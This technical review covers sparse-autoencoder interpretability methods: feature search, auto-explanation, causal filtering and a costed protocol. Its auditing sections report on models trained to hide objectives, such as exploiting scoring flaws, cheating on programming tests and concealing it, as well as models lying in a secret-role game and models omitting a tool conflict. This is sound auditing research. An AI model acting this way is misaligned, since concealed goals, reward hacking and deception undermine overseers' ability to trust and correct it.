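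In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks where the concept is known in advance from tasks where it has to be discovered. SAEs tend to do worse than simpler methods on the first kind, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs. In one evaluation they cite, covering 113 classification tasks, a classifier trained on SAE features did no better than one trained on the raw activations. For a task such as finding out what makes people click on a headline, nobody can supply the concept in advance, but an SAE's dictionary contains a long list of candidates. When researchers applied this method to data on which chatbot answers people prefer, they found that people often chose toxic answers and often passed over answers that stressed environmental sustainability.

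This is a good argument for having a large dictionary, but a weaker one for explaining every feature in it. In the headline study, the researchers selected the features that predicted clicks and generated explanations for only those. Peng and colleagues' other main example is a model that plans its rhymes. After the model writes a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" is active before the model begins the line that ends with that word. The researchers didn't know beforehand which concept they would find, but they found it by studying a prompt they had chosen.

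People who know which behaviour they are studying can discover unexpected concepts without explaining every feature. The reason to use full auto-interpretation instead is to look for behaviour that nobody knows about.

### Searching public collections

Neuronpedia's search by explanation now covers 50 million features and other vectors. Visitors can also enter their own text, which the site runs through the model to list the features that match best. This can find a feature even if its explanation is wrong, but only if the text activates it. Researchers can also query the collection from their own programs or run a private copy of Neuronpedia with their own models and dictionaries.

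Typing a query still requires knowing what to look for. Marcílio-Jr and Eler built a map of SmolLM2's features for people who don't know. It places features with similar explanations close together and lets the user zoom in from broad groups to single features. A feature far from any group may represent a rare concept. When they zoomed in on the punctuation group, they found a feature that specialises in dashes and list markers. This is a modest discovery, and they didn't measure whether people find more with the map than with ordinary search.

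The map also seems to contain a false discovery. Marcílio-Jr and Eler marked each active token with double angle brackets for the explainer. Several of the resulting explanations treat the brackets as part of the text, and one describes interface words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". Marcílio-Jr and Eler then list placeholder markers of the same form among the concepts they discovered. This concept more likely comes from the explainer's instructions than from the text itself, though some web pages do contain such brackets. Anyone who searches these explanations for placeholder syntax will probably get features that respond to something else.

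### The auditing exercise

A stronger test is whether explanations help people find something researchers have hidden. In Anthropic's 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). SAE features were one source of evidence, alongside conversations with the model and searches of its training data, so this result doesn't show how much the features contributed.

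Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) later repeated the exercise with AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of runs and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to the agents' success. One agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. A broad search can help in such cases, because few people would have thought to write prompts about bottled water. But Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same model, and planted behaviours may differ from those that arise by themselves.

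*AuditBench* covers many more cases and is less encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and extra training not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses per run. For the SAE tool, the researchers ran the model on 50 generic prompts, took the top 50 features at each token, and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. This method therefore didn't require knowing the behaviour in advance, and it didn't filter features by their effect.

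It helped little with any type of model. An agent that could only talk to the target model succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the target. It used another language model to write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

The SAE tool did help in one case that Sheshadri and colleagues highlight. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Without extra tools, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool, it saw features for AI governance and for criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8. They picked this case because the tool helped, so some of the improvement may be luck. Three other tools did better than the SAE tool on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 runs.

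In another case, the agents didn't follow up a good clue. A model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The SAE tool found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for this kind of cheating. A more capable agent might have made better use of the clue, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model and Anthropic has since released stronger ones. Even so, finding a relevant feature doesn't by itself show what the model is doing.

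### Reusing explanations for a new model

Public explanations are most useful if they still apply when new models come out, but an SAE is normally trained on one model, so each new model needs a new dictionary and new explanations. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tried to avoid this by training one dictionary of 65,536 features on four models at once. They explained these features once and treated the explanations as hypotheses to check.

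To study a fifth model, they run the same text through all five. If z lists the shared features' activations and h is the new model's activation vector, they fit a matrix D so that

h ≈ Dz

Each column of D then shows how the new model represents one shared feature, and the existing explanation carries over. Whatever the shared features miss is the residual:

r = h − Dz

They train a second, separate dictionary on r.

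One test used Mistral and Qwen models, each with three odd objectives planted in it, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The planted objective ranked first in the second dictionary in all six cases, and intervening on it stopped the behaviour. However, that dictionary's features have no existing explanations to reuse. The old explanations mainly helped here to rule out what was already familiar, and the feature the auditor wanted still had to be explained from scratch.

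The shared features also left much of the new models' activity unexplained, with 59 per cent of the variance missed in Mistral and 73 per cent in Qwen, compared with 31 to 53 per cent in the models used for training. Reusing the old explanations therefore saves some work, but an auditor who relied only on them would currently miss most of the variation in a new model.

### Features that matter without a measured effect

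*AuditBench* includes a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Suppose this model has a feature for users who work at Anthropic. If the test prompts ask for capital cities, removing the feature changes nothing, so a causal filter drops it. But the feature's activity shows that the model distinguishes these users from others. An auditor who noticed this could ask for feedback as an Anthropic employee and as someone else, and compare the answers.

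A feature can therefore be a useful sign of what the model represents, even if it has no effect on the tested prompts. It may matter on other prompts, or another feature may carry the same information. But the example is hypothetical, and none of the tools that read the model's internals helped Sheshadri and colleagues' agent find this behaviour. The agent found it by having the model write messages as if it were the user, which produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

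An active feature is also weak evidence on its own. It might respond to the word "Anthropic" without representing anything about the user. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, its activation is evidence of association. The auditor can learn more by describing the same employer without naming it and checking whether the feature is still active.

### What a random sample shows

Learning what a dictionary contains takes less work with a random sample of features than with all of them. In Meng and colleagues' random sample of 200 features, 23 had usable explanations, which suggests that roughly 8 to 17 per cent of features in the whole dictionary would have one. The same count among pruned features wouldn't support such an estimate, because those features were selected for one task.

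A random sample of features is likely to miss rare ones. If ten features in a dictionary of 262,000 concern a hidden goal, a sample of 200 has less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. Even if none of the 200 concerned deception, the dictionary could plausibly contain nearly 4,000 features that do. Explaining every feature avoids this problem. Google's PAIR research group labelled and mapped all 16,384 features of one Gemma Scope dictionary. Readers can search the map for a single feature or see the overall balance of topics. Many features concern programming, which probably reflects the training data.

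But even a complete set of explanations covers only what the SAE learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes an artificial test with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so the rare concepts an auditor most needs help finding may be missing from the dictionary.

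### SAEs on random models

Another objection is that features can look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing.

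The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. In a control, the trained model received a fresh random vector for each token, so the same word had a different input vector each time. Scores fell to nearly chance. The fuzzing test therefore measured something real about the text, but it couldn't show that the model had learned it.

A random model can still pass on the structure of its input. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few concept directions, written x = Cz, where the columns of C are the directions and z is a list of mostly zero strengths. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W gives

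Wx = (WC)z

Multiplying by a matrix changes the directions but not z, so an SAE may still be able to recover z. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, though. In small artificial tests, Heap and colleagues found that random feed-forward networks might make the data sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the results for language models.

They did find a difference between the features of trained and random models. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

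H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

Here p_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature active only on "Tuesday" has H = 0, and one equally active on ten tokens has H = 2.3. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, as expected if features there respond to broader ideas. In the random models, H tended to stay lower, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to explain, which is probably why they score well.

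Heap and colleagues conclude that average scores aren't enough evidence of learned computation, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. The gap between trained and random models was larger for their smallest models, and they cite two earlier studies in which trained models did clearly better, one on one-layer language models and one on chess. They suggest that useful chess concepts may not be sparse in the way words are.

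The best way to use explanations to search for behaviour is to test the behaviour directly. If a feature suggests that a model recommends bottled water too often, the auditor can ask the model for recommendations, and the result doesn't depend on the explanation's score. Random versions of the model would still be a useful baseline for claims about what a dictionary reveals, because a feature type that is just as common in them provides little evidence about the effects of training.

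Causal pruning doesn't fully avoid the objection. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested partly random SAEs whose explanations scored nearly as well as those of fully trained ones. These SAEs also matched fully trained ones, 0.73 to 0.72, on a test of whether researchers could use features to make precise edits to a trained language model. So a successful intervention doesn't show that the SAE learned a meaningful direction. Pruning does have one advantage, because it starts from something the trained model can do, and a random model has no correct answers to trace.

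### Searches misled by explanations

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked for features involved in lying. They put models in a game where admitting their secret role would probably make them lose, and all 38 models lied at least once. In Gemma, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Of the features they examined, only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. They adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying, although the same method did stop it from mentioning bananas.

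The labels may have accurately described the texts that activate the features. But a feature that is active on stories about betrayal needn't be active when a model tells a lie. The search went wrong because an explanation of inputs doesn't describe what the model is doing, and explaining more features this way wouldn't fix that. Adding output-side explanations might help, but the direct remedy is to collect examples of the model lying and see which features are active.

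Using 149 prompts about insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues compared average feature activations between answers that made the illegal trade and answers that refused, without relying on labels to choose features. The two groups looked clearly different in their charts. But the features that differed most concerned topics such as trade quantities and securities regulation, so the difference may come from the wording of the prompts rather than any decision to break the law. The study was small and preliminary, and some models had as few as two trials in the game.

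Wrong explanations are common even without such a mismatch. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that 38 per cent of the explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source tool, failed. Some were factually wrong, and others missed that a feature was best understood through its output. Their own agent, which could run experiments and revise its explanations, scored 82 per cent, compared with 84 for Delphi and 58 for human experts. Either the experts wrote worse explanations or the score doesn't reflect what experts notice, and in both cases someone searching a collection can't rely on a high score. Public explanations also vary in age. When Neuronpedia announced its platform for researchers in 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the explanations, and the founders described them as "not currently amazing".

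Peng and colleagues have a good way to catch false leads. Once a search has suggested a concept, researchers can stop using the feature and label the data for that concept directly. If the feature was unreliable, the pattern won't hold in the labeled data. This works only for features that the search returns. If a wrong explanation keeps the relevant feature out of the results, the auditor has nothing to check and may be reassured by the empty result.

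### Features with no effect

Explaining every feature is meant to find behaviour that a chosen set of prompts doesn't show. Most features in a full set will have no measurable effect on any one task, but that effect is measured only on the prompts somebody chose. Cost is a weak objection to explaining them all, since EleutherAI could already explain a feature for a fraction of a cent in 2024.

Explaining every feature also takes up the investigator's attention, which is a more serious problem. On the *AuditBench* models with the stronger training against confessing, agents with tools that read or altered the model's internals did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents without them, averaged across five tools including SAEs. One tool steered models towards honesty, which often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents then spent their time on false leads. Irrelevant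 features could distract an investigator in the same way.

Sheshadri and colleagues filtered the SAE output for common themes because the raw output was too long and noisy for the agents. So someone who explains every feature still has to choose which explanations to read. But they can choose after seeing what the features seem to mean, and can change their choice later without generating new explanations.

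## Combining broad and causal selection

Several recent methods choose features in stages. They shortlist features from a dictionary with a measure that takes little compute, test only the shortlisted features by intervening on them, and explain the few that pass that test.

### A broad shortlist and then a causal test

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Insight to Action*, use this approach to choose training data. Their method, Interpretability-Guided Data Selection (IGDS), first keeps the features that are active on most examples of a task (80 per cent, say) at one chosen token, such as the last token of the prompt. For mathematics in Gemma 2 2B, only 0.09 per cent of features passed. IGDS then doubles each remaining feature's contribution to the activation vector and measures the average change in performance over M examples:

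Δ(f) = (1/M) Σ [P_amplified(x_i) − P_original(x_i)]

The best feature raised accuracy by 12 points. Shi and colleagues then ranked the training examples by how strongly they activated that feature and fine-tuned the model on the top half.

The fine-tuned model scored 37.8 on a mathematics test, compared with 32.2 when trained on all the data and 29.2 when trained on a random half. The paper's headline gain of 17.4 per cent is the relative improvement over training on all the data. In the other eight combinations of model and task, that improvement was only 0.2 to 3.4 per cent.

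Both stages seem to help. Starting from random features instead of frequently active ones lowered the score to 29.2, no better than using a random half of the data. Skipping the intervention and using every frequently active feature gave 33.0, though this also changed the number of features. Using the top five features by measured effect gave 31.8, lower than with no causal filter. The method may therefore depend more on finding one very good feature than on ranking the rest well.

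The same feature ranked first when Shi and colleagues repeated the search with three different mathematics datasets, which is encouraging. With one of those datasets, though, the top translation feature ranked fifth, so some selected features may help with tasks in general. Turning up the top mathematics feature also made words such as "answer" and "final" more common, so it may partly help the model finish its answers rather than reason better.

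Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started from a much larger dictionary of 2.1 million features for one layer of GPT-4o. They had fine-tuned the model on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They took the 1,000 features whose average activation on 44 test prompts had risen most during fine-tuning, and steered the original model with each. They interpreted only the ten features that stood out for producing malicious answers while keeping the text coherent. The strongest was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original model malicious, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better.

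At PIE's price of $0.0235 per feature, explaining the whole dictionary would have cost about $49,000, and explaining ten features would have cost 24 cents. The second figure excludes the cost of steering with 1,000 features and grading the answers.

The shortlist had to be long because the final ten features ranked between 10th and 573rd by increase in activation, and only four were in the top 100.

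OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also applies the same procedure to the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. Turning up the feature with the largest fall reduced misaligned answers to below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. This feature is most active where the assistant's answer begins. Many of the best features for restoring good behaviour did little when researchers turned them down in the original model, so a search that relied on that test would have missed them.

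### Shortlisting by attribution

A change in activation doesn't show that a feature causes the behaviour, and measuring the change requires a second model for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rank features using only one model that sometimes misbehaves. For each prompt they collect a bad completion and a good one, and estimate each feature's contribution to both:

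δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation vector at a prompt token, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the completion's loss with respect to a. They subtract the good completion's δ from the bad one's and average over tokens and prompts. Both completions follow the same prompt, so a is the same and only g differs. If (a − ā) · d is 3, and g · d is −0.2 for the bad completion and −0.05 for the good one, the δ values are 0.6 and 0.15, which differ by 0.45.

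One experiment compared the top 100 features by attribution with the top 100 by change in activation, using 35 pairs of completions from a model trained on inaccurate health information. More of the attribution features could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. Both results held for 148 pairs from a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. One feature, linked to provocative and extreme language, ranked first by attribution in both cases and had the strongest effect when amplified.

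Steering shows what a feature can do, which isn't quite what attribution estimates. The attribution formula also uses the whole activation vector's projection onto the feature's direction and ignores the SAE's encoder, so a feature can get a high score at a token where it is inactive in the SAE.

Both shortlists depend on having examples of the bad behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also tried the first stage using only the fine-tuning data. The feature for morally questionable characters and three features for sarcasm were still among the top 100. Explaining those 100 features would have cost $2.35 and might have led someone to suspect the problem. But the second stage still needs a known behaviour to grade. The changes were also probably unusually easy to see because the fine-tuning was so narrow.

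### Selecting features that predict an outcome

Researchers can't use a causal filter on the model if the outcome happens outside it, as when readers click on a headline. In the headline study mentioned earlier, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, selected features by prediction instead. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains a small SAE on numerical summaries of the texts and then fits a lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero:

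minimise (1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Here, y contains the outcomes, Z the feature activations and β the coefficients. The method adjusts λ until exactly 20 features have non-zero coefficients. GPT-4o then writes three explanations for each feature, and the method keeps the one that best separates texts that activate the feature strongly from those that activate it weakly.

In the final test, another language model, rather than the SAE, labels new texts by whether they fit each explanation, and the researchers check whether these labels predict the outcome. The labels predicted the outcome for 45 of 60 explanations across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, compared with 24 for the best of the other methods. Producing the 20 explanations for the speeches cost $1.29 at January 2025 prices. It cost $0.15 when only one explanation was written per feature, with no alternatives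 to compare.

Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on how much predictive power an explanation can lose. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the feature, or with and without the concept in its explanation. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

S(explanation) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts without the concept, share where the feature is inactive)

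Precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept. Suppose S is 0.3, precision and recall are both 0.9, and the other two shares are both 0.95. Then δ is about 0.11, so the explanation is guaranteed to separate the outcomes by at least 0.19. If precision falls to 0.7, δ rises to 0.32, which is larger than S, so the bound no longer guarantees any separation.

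Lasso often keeps only one of several features that carry the same information. This works well for a short list of distinct hypotheses, but in a circuit study it could omit a backup feature. A feature may also predict the outcome only because it correlates with another factor, such as the type of restaurant. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that researchers can account for such factors. If the outcome is the model's own output, attribution is the better choice, since Guo and colleagues found that features selected by attribution had larger effects than those selected by correlation.

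### Dropping weak activations instead of whole units

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, filter by activation strength instead of by a unit's estimated effect. They study neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Because this is an average, the damage could still be more serious on rare kinds of text.

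They also grouped each neuron's strong activations by the computation they support. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote descriptions from experiments, and a judge used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time, but the inactive passages were random text, which is easy to reject.

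This suggests a better way to choose the examples an explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that weak activations sometimes broaden an explanation usefully and sometimes make it vaguer. If researchers first test which activations affect the loss, they can justify leaving out the rest. In principle, the same test would work for SAE features.

The 92.2 per cent figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models under the same limit on the rise in loss. The share of neurons needed at each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore leave more activity to explain, although they are proportionally sparser.

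Studying neurons removes the need to train a dictionary, and Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. But the outputs of neurons need explaining as much as those of features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that promotes "John" both when the subject is a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they select neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the output. The selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers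 trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search.

### Explaining a whole activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid choosing features altogether. One language model turns an activation vector h into a few short paragraphs, and a second turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, with a penalty that helps to keep the text readable. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

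FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The first model could in theory have hidden information in odd wording, but paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the figure only slightly.

The paragraphs contain many false claims about the prompt. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims are more reliable when they recur at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the paragraphs mainly to form hypotheses, which they test by other means. In one case, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic question with the answer 491 and gave it a tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The paragraphs suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this,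 because a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

They also gave the method to AI agents investigating a model with a hidden objective, trained like the one in Anthropic's earlier auditing exercise. Agents with these explanations could find the root cause without seeing the training data. SAE tools didn't reliably help in any setup. The SAE, trained on general text, had features for single quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea connecting them, which was to exploit known errors in the model that scored answers. The new method's results also depended on the layer, and at a later one its explanations mentioned specific quirks but not the connection.

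Explaining one activation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining a 20-token prompt at a single layer takes about 10,000. Each new prompt needs new explanations, whereas a feature's explanation can be reused. The main stage of training took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

### A working protocol

Suppose a researcher has $300 to find out why Gemma 2 2B sometimes continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". Explaining and scoring a feature costs $0.0235, as in PIE, and having a person read the explanation costs $1.39, as estimated earlier.

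1. State the purpose. Here the behaviour is known, so a causal filter makes sense. To look for unknown behaviour, which Peng and colleagues consider the best use of SAEs, the researcher would spend more on a broad search.
2. Fix the prompts and the output measure before ranking anything. The researcher writes 200 sentence openings of this kind, including some that the model gets wrong, and pairs each with a version that has a singular subject ("The key to the cabinet"). The measure is log P("are") − log P("is"). Another 200 pairs with different sentence structures are for testing only.
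3. Rank the features by two methods with different weaknesses. Attribution patching with slopes from the original prompt can miss features that back each other up. With slopes from the paired prompt, it can miss features that work only together. The researcher takes features from the top of each list in turn until there are 500. If the aim were steering, a feature's downstream connections might be a useful third ranking, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).
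4. Remove known artefacts, such as features aligned with the dominant direction, and fill the gaps from further down the lists.
5. Explain the 500 features together with 500 random ones that are active on the same prompts, matched by layer and by how often they are active. A person reads 100 of the selected features and 50 of the random ones without knowing which are which.
6. Spend what is left on features that turn out to matter, such as those close to the cut-off.
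7. Test the whole selection on the second set of prompts, by keeping only the selected features and then by removing only those features. Report what was left out: how many active features the filter dropped, how many artefacts it removed, how many explanations were poor, and how much of the verb preference the selection fails to reproduce.

| Item | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two rankings on 200 pairs of prompts | | $2.40 |
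| Explaining and scoring features | 1,000 | $23.50 |
| Reading selected features | 100 | $139.00 |
| Reading random features | 50 | $69.50 |
| Explaining, scoring and reading on demand | 46 | $65.02 |
| Total | | $299.42 |

The first line uses PIE's GPU time and the same assumed rent of $0.50 an hour. The final test needs only a few runs per prompt, so it adds very little.

About nine tenths of the money pays for a person's time, so a cheaper explainer would hardly change the plan. With 500 features in each group, the researcher could detect a difference of about 0.03 between the groups' average detection scores. The random features also give a rough check on what the filter missed. If none of the 50 looks relevant to verbs, as many as 6 per cent of the discarded features could still be relevant, at 95 per cent confidence, or about 350 features if the filter discarded 6,000 active ones. A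 larger random sample would narrow this range, but each extra feature costs $1.39 to read.

### What to ask of a published selection

A reader can check most published selections with a few questions.

- How long was the shortlist, and where in it did the final features rank? In OpenAI's search for features that restored good behaviour, one of the best ten ranked 950th out of 1,000, so there may well have been more beyond the cut-off.
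- Could the method have found features that oppose the behaviour as well as those that support it?
- Does the intervention show what a feature can do when turned up, or what it contributed to the original answer?
- Did the researchers decide how many features to keep before they saw the final results? In the IGDS study, using five features instead of one lowered the mathematics score from 37.8 to 31.8.
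- Did they test the selection on prompts with a different structure from those they used to choose it?
- How do random active features score on the same measures?
- What happens to the behaviour if the researchers remove the features they couldn't explain?

The last question refers to a test from Makelov and colleagues' 2024 work on evaluating SAEs. A circuit can reproduce a behaviour well and have a good average explanation score even if the few features that nobody can explain do most of the work. To check, researchers can remove those features from the circuit and compute

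share explained = (m(explained features only) − m(∅)) / (m(whole circuit) − m(∅))

This is the faithfulness formula with the whole circuit in place of the full model. Suppose a circuit has 100 features, 60 of them with good explanations. If m is 0.8 for the whole circuit, 0.3 for the 60 explained features alone and 0 with no features, the explained features account for 38 per cent of what the circuit does. Removing any 40 features might lower m by a similar amount, so the researchers should compare this result with the effect of removing random sets of 40 from the same circuit.
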